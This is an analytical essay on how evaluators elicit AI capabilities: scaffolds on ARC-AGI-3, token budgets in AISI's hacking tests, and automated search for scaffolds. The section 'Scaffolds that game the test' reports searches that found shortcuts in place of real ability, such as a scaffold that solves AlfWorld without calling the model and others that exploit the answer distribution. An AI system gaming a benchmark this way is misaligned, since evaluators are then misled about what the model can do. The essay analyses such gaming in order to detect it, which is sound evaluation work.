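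This change raised the average score on ARC-AGI-3 by 1.4 to 7.3 points in all four combinations of model and reasoning setting. The smallest gain amounts to about a third of one game, which could be luck, but the instruction also helped in seven of eight comparisons on a separate set of mazes. Rodionov developed the instruction on ARC-AGI-3 and didn't use the maze results to choose it, so the mazes are better evidence that it works generally. On the command-line tasks from Terminal-Bench 2.1, scores changed by −1.5 to +2.3 points. The instruction seems to help models explore unfamiliar games but has no clear effect on more ordinary computer work.

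Specialised help added more. With GPT-5.5 at high effort, the most specialised agent beat Baseline by 25.6 points. The single instruction accounts for 7.3 of those points and the restart script for another 11.1. Every agent had already received a description of the game that explained when to restart, but the model did better when a script handled restarts. At the xhigh setting, the most specialised agent beat Baseline by 21 points with both GPT-5.5 and the stronger GPT-5.6 Sol.

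The gains also took more tokens. With GPT-5.5 at high effort, the most specialised agent used nearly seven times as many as Baseline, after weighting different kinds of token by price. Rodionov couldn't tell how much of the gains came from a better procedure and how much from more thinking. More material to learn from doesn't always help either, since GPT-5.5 scored lower in every comparison when it was given seven tutorial mazes before the real one.

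GPT-5.6 Sol made most of its improvement on the public games without a specialised procedure. It scored 13.3% in ARC Prize's scaffold, 38.3% with OpenAI's two features, 89.6% in Rodionov's Baseline and 97.9% in the most specialised agent. These figures come from different tests, though. Rodionov allowed up to 1,500 actions per level and gave the model pictures as well as text. All four of Rodionov's agents also received a description explaining that the games are deterministic and what each key usually does. ARC Prize's prompt includes neither detail. Rodionov treats the description as part of the task because it is the same for all four agents. That is fair for comparing them, but even Baseline had some help written for ARC-AGI-3.

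### Which score counts

ARC Prize favours a common scaffold because it doesn't want to credit a model with the ingenuity of whoever wrote the scaffold. It compares the model to a person who walks into its testing centre without having heard of the games. Using the same scaffold for every model also makes the models easier to compare. In ARC Prize's official results, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8%, Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2% and Astra scored 62.7%, which suggests large differences between the models.

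Scores from the best scaffolds may not show these differences. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that Nvidia built a scaffold in which Opus 5 cleared every level. Strands Agents, which makes agent software, claims 99.95% for Opus 5 in its own general-purpose scaffold. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard*, which lists self-reported results, includes a score of 100% on the public games for a scaffold called Tycho. ARC Prize does not normally verify such claims, and some may cover only the public games. If the claims are right, the best available scores can no longer distinguish Opus 5 from Astra.

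But they would also mean that 30.2% was a very loose lower bound on what Opus 5 could do. OpenAI argues that evaluators should use the settings customers use, and says it trains its models with their private reasoning retained and deploys them that way in ChatGPT and Codex. A scaffold that discards the reasoning applies the same rule to every model, but it most hurts those that have learned to rely on retained reasoning. It also isn't obviously closer to the human test, since people don't forget their reasoning after every move.

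It is also disputed whether the common scaffold gave every model the same features. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize may have run Sol through an older type of interface that lacked features already available for Claude. If so, part of Opus 5's lead over Sol came from the interface. OpenAI's 38.3% doesn't show that Sol is ahead, because that score is for the public games and Opus 5's 30.2% is for the semi-private ones. ARC Prize describes the public games as easier in its paper but harder in its testing policy.

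François Chollet, who co-founded ARC Prize, answered OpenAI with a rule that forbids scaffolds made for the benchmark or containing knowledge of its format. The rule allows general settings that weren't developed for ARC-AGI-3 and that every customer can use. Chollet conceded that letting each company use different settings creates "a potential parity issue", but thought this acceptable if testers report the settings and the cost.

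The rule allows OpenAI's two features and excludes Rodionov's restart script. It is less clear whether the rule allows the instruction to stop and report. The instruction contains no knowledge of ARC-AGI-3 and also helps in mazes, but Rodionov developed it on ARC-AGI-3. It would be excluded if the rule were based on where help comes from, but not if the rule were based on what the help contains. Testing on an unrelated benchmark seems a better way to decide, because it shows whether the help works on other tasks.

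### The model and the complete agent

Zhu and colleagues would first ask what is competing. They call the answer the "candidate boundary", which separates the competitor's parts from those the tester must hold constant. If the competitor is a model, every model needs the same memory policy. If it is a complete agent, memory is part of the agent and may differ. Astra's 62.7% would then be a score for a model in a reference set-up, and its 99.9% a score for an agent made up of Astra and OpenAI's memory features. Zhu and colleagues recommend separate leaderboard tracks for models and agents. ARC Prize now labels and reports its two kinds of result separately.

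Labeling scores prevents some real mistakes. After Astra's release, many reports compared its 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, which came from the Standard harness. TNW, which had made the same comparison, later noted that Astra's like-for-like score was 62.7%. OpenAI's launch post, *GPT-6 Astra*, claims that the model "saturates ARC-AGI-3" at 99.9%. According to TNW, the draft sent to journalists before publication gave 98.6%, which matches the Provider Adapter score at the max setting.

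The distinction still leaves unclear what counts as part of the model. ARC Prize gives models no tools in its standard test, but it accepts in its paper that a model may use tools behind the company's interface, where testers can't see them. If OpenAI made compaction a permanent part of its service, it could count as part of the model. ARC Prize expects good scaffold ideas to become part of models, as step-by-step reasoning did when it went from a prompting technique to a built-in feature of o1. A company could therefore raise its model's official score by moving software from the tester's side of the interface to its own.

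Zhu and colleagues also acknowledge that a reference scaffold isn't neutral and may suit some model families better than others. They accept this because they claim only that one model beat another in that set-up. ARC Prize, however, wants to show the public how close AI is to human-level general intelligence, and a result that holds only in one scaffold only weakly supports such a broad conclusion. Zhu and colleagues suggest choosing several set-ups in advance and reporting the range of scores. For Astra at the max setting, that range would be 62.7% to 98.6%.

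Readers given a range must still choose the score that fits their decision. A company that wants to put a new model into its existing software needs the model's score in that software, which may not resemble either of ARC Prize's scaffolds. An evaluator looking for dangerous abilities should give more weight to the higher score, because users can switch on the same features. ARC Prize's objection to specialised help would also matter less to that evaluator, since an attacker can write a scaffold for a single target and doesn't need it to work anywhere else.

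## How much computing the test allows

A test can give a model good tools and memory but still stop it too early. For a long time, evaluators gave this little attention because older agents usually got stuck well before they ran out of tokens. In 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) gave models much larger token budgets than usual and measured how their scores changed.

AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, a March 2026 post written with the testing company Irregular, covers hacking. AISI's later post, *More compute, more capability*, adds software, maths, academic questions and medicine. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) describes the experiments in detail.

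They tested six Anthropic and OpenAI models on five benchmarks, with a ReAct scaffold and budgets of 5 to 30 million tokens per attempt. They also reused results from AISI's hacking tests, which allowed up to 50 million tokens, or 100 million for one long exercise. The scaffold summarised earlier text when the conversation got too long. On the five main benchmarks, a model could submit up to 999 answers per attempt. In half of the attempts the scaffold reported whether each answer was right, and in the other half it confirmed only that the answer had been saved.

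### Drawing a capability curve

A capability curve plots a model's score against the number of tokens it may use. Evaluators can plot the whole curve by running each attempt once with the largest budget and recording κ, the number of tokens the model had used when it first gave a correct answer. The score at a smaller budget *t* is the share of attempts with κ ≤ *t*.

For example, suppose a model makes five attempts at a task and succeeds after 1 million, 4 million and 15 million tokens, while the other two attempts fail. Its measured success rate would be 20% with a limit of 2.5 million tokens, 40% with 10 million and 60% with 50 million. If the success rate is still rising at the largest limit, the 60% is a lower bound on what the model could do with more tokens.

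McFadyen and colleagues decide whether a curve has levelled off by comparing the score at the full budget with the score at half of it. They call the remaining growth weak if the score rose by less than 0.3 percentage points over that last doubling, which is equivalent to one point per tenfold increase in tokens. By this rule, all ten models tested on the hacking tasks were still improving at 50 million tokens. The threshold is low, though, so a curve that gained only half a point in the last doubling would also count as rising.

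A curve drawn this way can never fall, because a model that finds the right answer and then replaces it with a wrong one still gets credit. When McFadyen and colleagues counted only the first or last answer in attempts without feedback, success rates dropped on most benchmarks.

The left end of the curve may also be too low, because it comes from runs with a large budget. METR (2026) points out in a review of ability measures that an agent may choose a different strategy for a day's work than for a week's. A model that knew it had only 2.5 million tokens might reach an answer sooner. METR recommends telling agents their budget, but says it is unclear how much difference this makes.

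### What the larger budgets added

On AISI's hacking tasks, each doubling of the token budget raised the success rate by about the same number of percentage points. Models solved about another 8% of the tasks when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens, which would be about six tasks on the full suite of 71. AISI says its samples were large enough to show the effect but too small to estimate success rates precisely.

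The later post reports that performance improved by about 25% on software tasks when the budget rose from 1 million to 10 million tokens, and by about 22% on academic questions with a budget of up to 5 million. The post doesn't specify whether these are percentage points or relative gains. McFadyen and colleagues report their gains in percentage points, measured from the upper end of the budgets that evaluators typically use.

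| Benchmark | Typical budget (tokens) | Largest budget (tokens) | Average gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (academic questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| FrontierMath (advanced maths) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench (command-line work) | 0.9 to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software problems) | 0.5 to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
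| HealthBench (medical advice) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

Since a curve can't fall, the average gain on Humanity's Last Exam between 1 million and 5 million tokens can't be more than the 11.9 points gained from 64,000 tokens onward. The 22% must therefore be a relative gain, at least as an average across models. The models averaged 41.7% at the full budget, so a relative gain of 22% means they rose from about 34%, or by seven to eight points. The 25% for software is presumably relative too, which would make it a gain of about 13 points, but the paper gives no scores at 1 million tokens to confirm this.

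A TerminalBench test with a limit near the lower end of the typical range would miss most of this gain, while one near the upper end would miss almost none. The FrontierMath result is less certain than its size suggests, because McFadyen and colleagues used only 12 problems, so 11.7 points is between one and two problems.

Feedback accounts for part of the gain on academic questions. With more tokens, models gained 15.5 points on Humanity's Last Exam when the scaffold gave feedback on whether each answer was right, but only 8.3 without it. Such feedback is realistic in hacking, but someone who asks a model an academic question usually can't tell it whether its answers are right, so the smaller gain is a better guide to ordinary use.

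On HealthBench, all six models levelled off within the usual 16,000 tokens. AISI's explanation is that more computing helps most when a model can check its own work, for instance by running code. McFadyen and colleagues add that the scaffold or the automatic marking may have hidden some improvement.

More computing can lower a score when only the final answer counts. In *When More Thinking Hurts* (2026), two open-weight models with 32 billion parameters did best on competition maths with about 12,000 tokens and got worse beyond that. The effect can also depend on the prompt. *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026) includes a task in which agents estimate redshift, the stretching of light from distant objects. The score is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than always guessing the average. With more time, the scores of agents given the least information fell from −0.43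 to −0.71, apparently because they pursued a wrong approach further. The scores of agents that also had a description of the task's interface rose from −0.61 to −0.38. An evaluator who tested only the first prompt would have concluded that more time lowers scores on this task.

### One long attempt or several short ones

Evaluators can use a computing budget serially, on one long attempt, or in parallel, on several independent ones. A long attempt gives the model time to explore and correct its mistakes, while several short ones let it start again without its earlier wrong ideas. McFadyen and colleagues compared one attempt that could use the whole budget with ten that each got a tenth of it.

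| Benchmark | One long attempt (% solved) | At least one of ten short attempts (% solved) | Total tokens at which ten attempts become better |
|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | 50.1 | 78.4 | about 23,000 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 41.7 | 60.6 | about 219,000 |
| TerminalBench | 65.7 | 72.0 | 5 to 10 million |
| FrontierMath | 62.5 | 65.3 | 9 to 10 million |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 67.3 | 70.1 | 23 to 30 million |

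Splitting the computing budget into several attempts helps even at small budgets on questions that a model can answer without tools. Software and maths tasks take more initial work, so ten attempts help only when each is long enough to make progress. The newest models gained less from splitting, and three of them did worse on FrontierMath with ten short attempts than with one long one.

The right-hand scores assume that somebody can recognise the correct answer among the ten. Marking errors may also explain part of the large gain on HealthBench. For this comparison, an answer counted as a success if it scored above 0.38 on a scale that normally runs from 0 to 1, and the marking model's scores often differed from those of stronger markers by 0.2 or more. McFadyen and colleagues argue that these errors cancel out because they go in both directions. But a task counts as solved if any of the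 ten attempts passes, so errors that raise a score matter more than errors that lower one.

*When Agents Slow Down* (2026) examined when starting again becomes better than continuing a session, using four agents on four benchmarks with budgets from 100,000 to 100 million tokens. It compared long sessions with repeated independent attempts. If all attempts are equally good on average, the best of ten will beat a single further attempt ten times out of eleven. Long sessions did better than this baseline at first and kept improving up to 100 million tokens, but they eventually gained less from extra tokens than new attempts would have. Scores from a single long session can therefore level off while the evaluator could still get a higher score by starting new ones.

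### Why a fixed budget cuts off the longest tasks first

AISI compared the number of tokens agents need with the time skilled people need, using 211 of METR's software tasks and 78 of its own hacking tasks. For each task, it used the successful run with the fewest tokens by any agent. Tasks that take people longer needed more tokens, and AISI describes the relationship as a power law with an exponent of about 0.7 to 1.0.

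AISI doesn't say which variable the exponent of 0.7–1.0 applies to. Tokens could grow as human time raised to that power, or human time could grow as tokens raised to that power. The two readings agree if the exponent is 1 but differ a lot if it is 0.7. McFadyen and colleagues' paper doesn't include this analysis, and AISI describes the work behind it as forthcoming. The table uses an assumed figure of 5 million tokens for a one-hour task.

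| Human time | Tokens ∝ time^0.7 | Tokens ∝ time | Time ∝ tokens^0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 285,000 | 83,000 | 14,000 |
| 1 hour | 5 million | 5 million | 5 million |
| 8 hours | 21 million | 40 million | 98 million |
| 40 hours | 66 million | 200 million | 970 million |

According to AISI, a one-minute task takes thousands of tokens, an hour-long task millions, and a week's work billions. Only the last column comes close to these figures, so the exponent probably applies to tokens. In that column, doubling a task's length requires about 2.7 times as many tokens.

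A limit of 2.5 million tokens would then be about six times what a ten-minute task needs, but only about a fortieth of what an eight-hour task needs. The model would fail the eight-hour task no matter how capable it was. The longest tasks that fit within the budget would take people about 37 minutes. With 50 million tokens, they would take about five hours, so a budget 20 times as large allows tasks about eight times as long.

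These calculations can't predict how many tokens a particular task will need. In "The Last Ones", an AISI exercise, the model must break into a simulated company network and steal data from a protected database. The attack has 32 steps, and AISI estimates a human expert would need about 20 hours. No model completed it with a budget below 30 million tokens, so a test with the common limit of 2.5 million would have shown only partial progress. A 20-hour task would need about 360 million tokens according to the last column, but a version of Claude Mythos Preview finished the exercise in tests that allowed at most 100 million.

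AISI acknowledges that individual tasks vary a great deal around the trend. Its choice of the run that used the least computing for each task may also distort the slope. Agents solve easy tasks many times, which gives those tasks more chances of a run that uses unusually little computing and makes the slope look steeper. Tasks that need more than the largest budget are missing from the data, which could make it look flatter. *How Efficient Is Your Agent?* (2026) treats unsuccessful runs as censored observations, which show only that the agent needed more computing than it got. Including such runs in the fit would give a better idea of how much computing the longest tasks need.

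### The effect on time horizons and trends

AISI normally allows 2.5 million tokens when it measures time horizons on hacking tasks. It says it keeps this limit so that results are comparable over time, and accepts that the results understate what leading models can do. With this limit, it estimated that Claude Sonnet 4.5 would succeed 80% of the time on tasks that take human experts 16 minutes.

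Raising the limit to 50 million tokens increased the 80% horizon of the leading models from about 2 hours to about 14. It also made progress look faster, with a trend about 60% steeper among models released over the past year. The Decoder's *UK's AI Security Institute finds standard benchmarks systematically underestimate what AI agents can actually do* gives a doubling time of 40 to 50 days at 50 million tokens, compared with 67 to 91 days at 2.5 million. A trend 60% steeper would shorten a doubling time of 80 days to 50 and raise a year's growth from about 24-fold to nearly 160-fold.

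The 14-hour figure is probably much less certain than the 2-hour one. METR quotes an AISI post as saying that without the 2.5-million limit, success rates are so high that horizons "become impossible to calculate". The later estimates come from a penalised fit, a statistical method that avoids extreme estimates when a model succeeds at nearly everything, so they depend partly on how strong the penalty is and on a few long tasks. METR's estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol were unstable for a similar reason. Any error in the 14-hour figure also affects the 60%.

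There is better evidence that newer models gain more from a large token budget, at least on some tasks. (AISI's post charts newer models pulling away from older ones, but labels the data as illustrative.) McFadyen and colleagues measured how quickly each model's score rose with additional tokens once the model had begun to succeed. Newer models' scores rose faster on the hacking tasks, FrontierMath and TerminalBench, but there was little or no such pattern on the other three benchmarks. The gains came mainly from solving harder tasks and solving them more reliably; using fewer tokens contributed less consistently.

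AISI also found that newer models did worse than their predecessors on roughly 10–30% of tasks. Some of these reversals could be due to chance. If two models each solve a task half the time and try it five times, the newer one will do worse about 38% of the time. Such reversals would be less common on tasks that both models nearly always solve or nearly always fail.

The hacking results may not carry over to other work. METR saw little change on its own tasks when it gave Opus 4.5 up to 32 million tokens. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* reports that performance levelled off at some number of tokens in every release period it examined. It estimates that a model trained with a tenth of the computing would need about 25 times as much computing at test time to match the score, and that this substitution works less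 well on hard, long tasks.

### Where to stop

Large token budgets are cheaper than they might sound. With AISI's limit of 50 million tokens, an attempt at a hacking task cost about $10 on average and at most $60. At that average, five attempts at each of 71 tasks would cost about $3,550.

Most of these tokens are old text that the scaffold resends at every step. In *AgentDecarbonizer* (2026), a study of 60 agent tasks, 99.1% of the tokens were input, and 94.6% of that input was cached, meaning that the provider had already processed it and could reuse the stored result. At these proportions, the model would write only about 450,000 tokens in an attempt that used 50 million.

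Methods of counting tokens vary. *Agent in a Bottle* (2026) counts each cached token as a tenth of a token and each output token as two. Under that rule, the same 50 million tokens would count as about 8.3 million. Two tests with a limit of 5 million tokens may therefore differ several-fold in how long they let a model work.

To choose a budget, AISI and Irregular suggest calculating the cost per success, which is the cost of all attempts divided by the number of successes. With a very small budget, almost every attempt fails, so each success is expensive. Increasing the budget lowers the cost per success at first, but eventually raises it again as more money goes to attempts that have already gone wrong. They recommend looking for the budget with the lowest cost per success, as in this invented example with 20 attempts.

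| Token limit | Successes | Total cost | Cost per success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 million | 1 | $12 | $12.00 |
| 10 million | 8 | $44 | $5.50 |
| 25 million | 12 | $90 | $7.50 |
| 50 million | 13 | $150 | $11.54 |

Cost per success is lowest at a limit of 10 million tokens, but the model succeeds in only 40% of attempts there, compared with 65% at 50 million. Choosing the limit with the lowest cost per success suits a company or an attacker with little money, but an evaluator who followed this rule would stop too early. Applying it to each task separately would help, because a task that the model first solves after 40 million tokens has no successes, and so no cost per success, at any lower limit.

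AISI's later post proposes a rule closer to the purpose of elicitation. AISI is working on "minimum informative budgets", which it would find by checking whether a model has stopped reaching harder tasks as the budget grows. On the hacking suite, this may take far more than 50 million tokens, since the latest models scored even higher with 100 million or more. When a score rises by a fixed amount with each doubling of the budget, each further rise takes as many additional tokens as the attempt has already used. AISI therefore also hopes to predict results at high budgets from runs with smaller ones, but doesn't yet know how well this can work.

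Evaluators without the budget to find where scores plateau can at least report where they stopped. McFadyen and colleagues looked at 61 sources that report scores on these benchmarks, and 42 gave no token limit.

### When the model costs as much as an expert

At some point a model could cost more than the person it is meant to match, but AISI's tests are far from that point. McFadyen and colleagues list a cost limit of about $80 for earlier tests of "The Last Ones" with up to 100 million tokens. An expert charging $100 an hour would cost $2,000 for the 20 hours. Even if the model succeeded once in ten attempts, each success would cost at most about $800.

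Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* separates two reasons for rising costs. If a model uses $4 of computing on a task worth $100 of human work and $80 on one worth $2,000, it costs 4% as much as the human work both times, and the increase comes only from the larger task. If the second task took $1,000 of computing, the model would be using much more computing for the same amount of human work. Only this kind of increase makes the model less competitive with people.

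joelbkr, in *Many Benchmarks Scores Would Appear Much Higher If You Let The AIs Use Adequate Labor*, argues that many tests give people far more resources than models. On PaperBench, where the task is to reproduce published AI research, people scored about twice as high as the best agent but had four times as long. That was perhaps reasonable in April 2025, when the best models stopped improving after a few hours, but it would be harder to justify for models that keep improving.

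METR's review includes a measure called the expenditure horizon, which is the largest budget at which an agent still does at least as well as a person with the same budget. If an agent speeds up a program more than an engineer would for $100 or $1,000, but the engineer catches up at $5,000 and does better beyond that, the expenditure horizon is $5,000. The measure has no finite value if the agent is better at every budget. In that case, METR suggests that evaluators can compare what the agent and the person would each spend to reach the same score.

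A company deciding whether to replace staff has little use for a score that costs more to achieve than paying staff to do the work. Anthropic's threshold for automated research sets such a limit at five times the cost of the staff. For dangerous abilities, the comparison with an expert's pay can mislead, because an attacker may not find an expert willing to take part in a crime at any ordinary wage. An attacker can also run many copies of a model at once. Most people may be unable to afford the most expensive runs today, but if the price of tokens fell tenfold, a result that costs $5,000 now would cost $500.

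## Letting software search for the best set-up

In most of the cases so far, people read the failed runs and decided what to change. A language model can do this work too. One model, the proposer, suggests a new prompt or scaffold, and a program uses it to run the model under test on the dev set. The proposer then receives the scores, and usually the transcripts, and suggests another change. The program keeps the versions that score well and repeats the cycle until the budget runs out.

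In *Automated Design of Agentic Systems* (2024), the proposer writes complete agents as code. It works from an archive of earlier agents, reviews each new design twice, and makes up to five attempts to fix one that crashes. In *Darwin Gödel Machine* (2025), coding agents rewrite their own code, but they can't change the rules for choosing which agent to modify next. This search also keeps an archive, so it can return to earlier agents.

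*GEPA* (Agrawal, Tan and colleagues, 2025) searches only over prompts. The program runs a prompt on a few tasks, then shows a model the transcripts and feedback such as error messages. The model rewrites the prompt, and the program tries the new version on the same tasks. The new version must improve the score before the program tests it on the larger set of tasks used for selection. The program also keeps prompts that do best on only a few tasks, because a search that always builds on the prompt with the best overall score can stop finding improvements.

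For HotpotQA, the original prompt for the second Wikipedia search contained only an instruction to write a query. GEPA's version included instructions to look for the missing documents and not to paraphrase the question. Across six benchmarks, GEPA beat reinforcement learning by 6% on average, with as few as one thirty-fifth of the runs. It worked for both models tested, Qwen3-8B and GPT-4.1 Mini, and the gains held on new questions. The comparison doesn't show how the old prompts would have done with more attempts.

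### A search over whole scaffolds

Lee, Nair and colleagues (2026), in *Meta-Harness*, let the proposer rewrite the whole scaffold. Their proposer is Claude Opus 4.6 running in Claude Code, and the search works as follows:

1. The program runs one or more starting scaffolds on the dev set and saves their code, scores and transcripts in folders.
2. The proposer searches the folders, looks for reasons why runs failed, and writes new scaffolds.
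3. The program checks that each new scaffold works at all, runs those that do on the dev set, and saves the results.
4. After a fixed number of rounds, the program takes the scaffolds with the best trade-offs between accuracy and the amount of text they use, and scores them on the test set.

A typical search tries about 60 scaffolds in 20 rounds and takes a few hours. Lee and colleagues don't report what a search costs. If each scaffold were run on 100 dev tasks at $2 per task, testing 60 scaffolds would cost $12,000, plus the cost of running the proposer.

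The log of a search on TerminalBench-2, a set of 89 command-line tasks, shows how the proposer responded to lower scores. The starting scaffold, Terminus-KIRA, solved 64.4% of the tasks. The first new scaffold removed stray markers from command output, and the second simplified the steps for finishing a task. Both also used a new prompt that told the agent to clean up after itself, and they scored 58.9% and 57.8%. The proposer attributed the lower scores to this prompt, which it thought had made agents delete files they still needed. It then restored the old prompt but still removed the stray markers, and this version scored 63.3%.

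Three more changes to existing parts of the scaffold also lowered the score. The seventh scaffold, the best of the run, left those parts alone and added a description of the computer to the start of the prompt, including the contents of the working folder and the programming languages installed. Agents usually spend their first two to four turns finding this out.

This resembles what METR's staff or Cursor's engineers do, and it has the same weakness. The gap between 63.3% and 64.4% is one task, and the drops that led the proposer to blame the prompt were five or six tasks, so some of its explanations may be for differences that arose by chance.

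Lee and colleagues tested the method in three areas.

| Tasks | Model | Comparison scaffold (%) | Scaffold from the search (%) | New tasks in the final test? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifying text, three datasets | GPT-OSS-120B | 40.9 (ACE, designed by hand) | 48.6 | Yes |
| Olympiad-level maths | Average of five models | 34.1 (no examples to consult) | 38.8 | Yes |
| TerminalBench-2 | Opus 4.6 | 74.7 (Terminus-KIRA) | 76.4 | No |
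| TerminalBench-2 | Haiku 4.5 | 33.7 (Terminus-KIRA) | 37.6 | No |

Most of the gain in classification came from LawBench, a dataset of Chinese court cases, where accuracy rose from 29% to 45%. Accuracy on chemical reactions fell by two points. The same scaffold averaged 73.1% on nine datasets that were not used in the search, compared with 70.2% for ACE.

In maths, the scaffold finds solved problems similar to the new one and puts them in the prompt. Lee and colleagues describe all five models as held out, but they had used one to choose the scaffold. The other four gained about five points on average, so the improvement carried over to other models. Most of the improvement came from having examples at all, since choosing them with an ordinary keyword search reached 37.5%.

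The TerminalBench-2 results are the weakest evidence, because the search and the final score used the same 89 tasks. Lee and colleagues checked the finished scaffold for answers to particular tasks, but this doesn't correct for luck in choosing the winner. The comparison scores also come from a public leaderboard, where Terminus-KIRA scored ten points higher than in the search log. A lead of 1.7 points means little if the two sources differ by that much.

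### The same budget without a search

A search uses many runs, and more runs can raise a score without any new scaffold. Lee and colleagues included one control for this in their classification experiment, in which the proposer wrote the same number of scaffolds without learning from earlier ones. The best of these scored 44.2% on the dev set, compared with 56.7% for the full search. Learning from earlier trials helped, but the control doesn't show what the old scaffold would have achieved with extra attempts at each task.

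Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) made that comparison for another search method, Agentic Harness Engineering, in *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents*. They gave each approach five runs per task on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a corrected version of the same benchmark, and averaged the results over Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4 mini. The model had to judge its own work unless it received feedback on whether each run had passed the task's tests.

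| Use of the runs | Without feedback (% solved) | With feedback (% solved at least once) |
|---|---|---|
| One run in the starting scaffold | 68.2 | 67.6 |
| Five independent attempts | 72.3 | 82.0 |
| Five attempts, each building on the last | 69.3 | 87.1 |
| Search for one scaffold for all tasks | 67.4 | 79.0 |
| Search for a separate scaffold for each task | 71.8 | 85.6 |

Plain repeated attempts did better than the search in both conditions. The comparison slightly disadvantages the search, which had only five rounds. A good scaffold can also keep helping on new tasks without another search, whereas extra attempts cost money every time. But when Wang and colleagues ran the search on 45 tasks and scored the result on 34 others, the average stayed at 63.2%. With so few test tasks, they could have missed a gain of several points, but a gain of 20 would have been hard to miss.

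Wang and colleagues got a very different result on the public games of ARC-AGI-3. The model could write itself notes, instructions and tools while it played, such as one that compares one screen with the next. With the same limit of 2,000 actions, this raised Opus 4.8's average score from 43.3% to 77.5% and GPT-5.6 Terra's from 21.1% to 38.2%. They think the search helped because the games are unfamiliar, leave a lot of room for improvement and give detailed feedback. By contrast, a command line is already enough for most Terminal-Bench tasks that the models can solve.

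Kim, Seo and colleagues (2026), in *Elicitation or Expansion?*, reran Meta-Harness with Claude Opus 5 as the proposer and gave the old and new scaffolds up to 128 attempts per task. On LawBench, the search raised GPT-OSS-20B's success rate on a single attempt by 25 points. Within 64 attempts, however, the old scaffold solved 53 of the 100 tasks and the new one 56. The search mainly made the model more reliable on tasks it could already solve sometimes. The old scaffold's elicitation gap would therefore look large to an evaluator who allows one attempt per task, but would almost disappear with 64.

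Some faults don't go away with more attempts. One HotpotQA question was about the producer of the film *Blow Out*. The old scaffold reused the original question as its second search query and never found the article on the producer in 128 attempts. The new scaffold searched for the producer's name, found the article 125 times and gave the right answer 122 times.

Kim and colleagues found less transfer to new datasets than Lee and colleagues had. On three of them, the share of tasks solved within 64 attempts was 6 to 11 points lower with the new scaffold than with the old one. This is partly because the new scaffold's code selected a prompt that allowed several answers when a dataset had 30 or more short labels. That suits court cases with several charges, but not Banking77, where each customer message has one correct label. Lee and colleagues' scaffold also failed to come first on Banking77,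 although it did well on most of their new datasets.

### Scaffolds that game the test

A search that rewards only the score will also reward shortcuts. In *Harness-Delta Attribution*, Ding, Lu and colleagues (2026) measured how much of a new scaffold's improvement comes from shortcuts and how much from extra computing. They ran the old scaffold with as much computing as the new one uses, and ran the new scaffold after disabling any shortcuts they could find.

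Suppose a search finds a new scaffold that raises a score from 40 to 70. The old scaffold scores 48 when it gets as much computing as the new one, and the new scaffold scores 55 without its shortcuts. Extra computing then accounts for 8 points of the gain (48 − 40) and shortcuts for 15 (70 − 55). The remaining 7 points are the most that a better design could have contributed.

Ding and colleagues applied this to 25 combinations of model, benchmark and search method, including Meta-Harness. In the 21 with a statistically significant gain, shortcuts accounted for an average of 54% of the gain and extra computing for 14%. The 54% is a minimum, because they could remove only the shortcuts they found.

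In the most extreme case, on the household text game AlfWorld, Meta-Harness expanded the scaffold for a 0.8-billion-parameter Qwen model from 66 lines of code to 503, and the success rate on the dev tasks rose to 100%. The new scaffold never called the model. It contained a list of where 47 kinds of object usually are and fixed recipes for heating, cooling and cleaning them. On a multiple-choice maths benchmark, several searches found which answer was most often correct.

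An evaluator who saw only the 100% score would credit a tiny model with planning that the code around it did. Counting the calls to the model would reveal the mistake. It is harder to spot a scaffold that solves most of the task and leaves a little to the model, but an evaluator could swap in a much weaker model and see whether the score falls.

Software tasks gave better results, and in some cases Ding and colleagues found no shortcuts. Even then, two of the four scaffolds that Meta-Harness produced for SWE-bench did worse than the originals on new tasks. Reading the code for shortcuts therefore can't replace a separate test set.

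### Elicitation with a price

Automated search appeals to evaluators mainly because they could state how hard they tried. A statement such as "Two engineers worked on the set-up for three weeks" is difficult to compare with another team's effort. A report could instead name the proposer, the starting scaffold, the dev tasks and the amount spent, and another laboratory could run the same search.

*HarnessOpt-Bench* (Ursekar, Shanker and colleagues, 2026) shows what such a procedure might look like, although its purpose is to compare proposers. The proposer may run the equivalent of four full passes through the dev tasks and four through a validation set, for which it sees only the total score. It can change the scaffold's code but not the model under test, the environment or the marking. A separate server holds the test tasks until the proposer submits its final scaffold. In most of the 111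 searches, the final scaffold's test score was lower than the best validation score.

The results also show that a stated budget doesn't guarantee a repeatable score. On OfficeQA, which asks questions about a collection of documents, the starting scaffold scored 34%. Searches by Claude Opus 5 in one coding scaffold raised the score to about 76% on average, while searches by GPT-5.6 Terra in another reached only 39%. Two searches by Kimi K3 under identical conditions ended at about 49% and 73%, so an evaluator who ran only the first would have underestimated the model by 24 points. The budget also didn't cover the proposer's computing, which had no limit.

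One way to handle this variation is to run several independent searches instead of one long one, as *Better Harnesses, Smaller Models* (2026) recommends. It also recommends a strong proposer over a cheaper one run for more rounds. More testing or revision may add little. In *Verify Smarter, Evolve Further* (2026), the search method that used the most test runs did not produce the best scaffolds, and in *BOXBOX* (2026), further rounds of revision did not reliably help.

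It is less clear how much a proposer needs to read. In Lee and colleagues' classification experiment, the best scaffold scored 56.7% on the dev set when the proposer could read full transcripts, but 41.3% when it could read only code and scores. Ursekar and colleagues found that proposers that spent more of their actions reading results made smaller gains. This doesn't show that reading is useless, because proposers may read more when they are stuck. Lee and colleagues' experiment is better evidence because it directly changed what the proposer could read.

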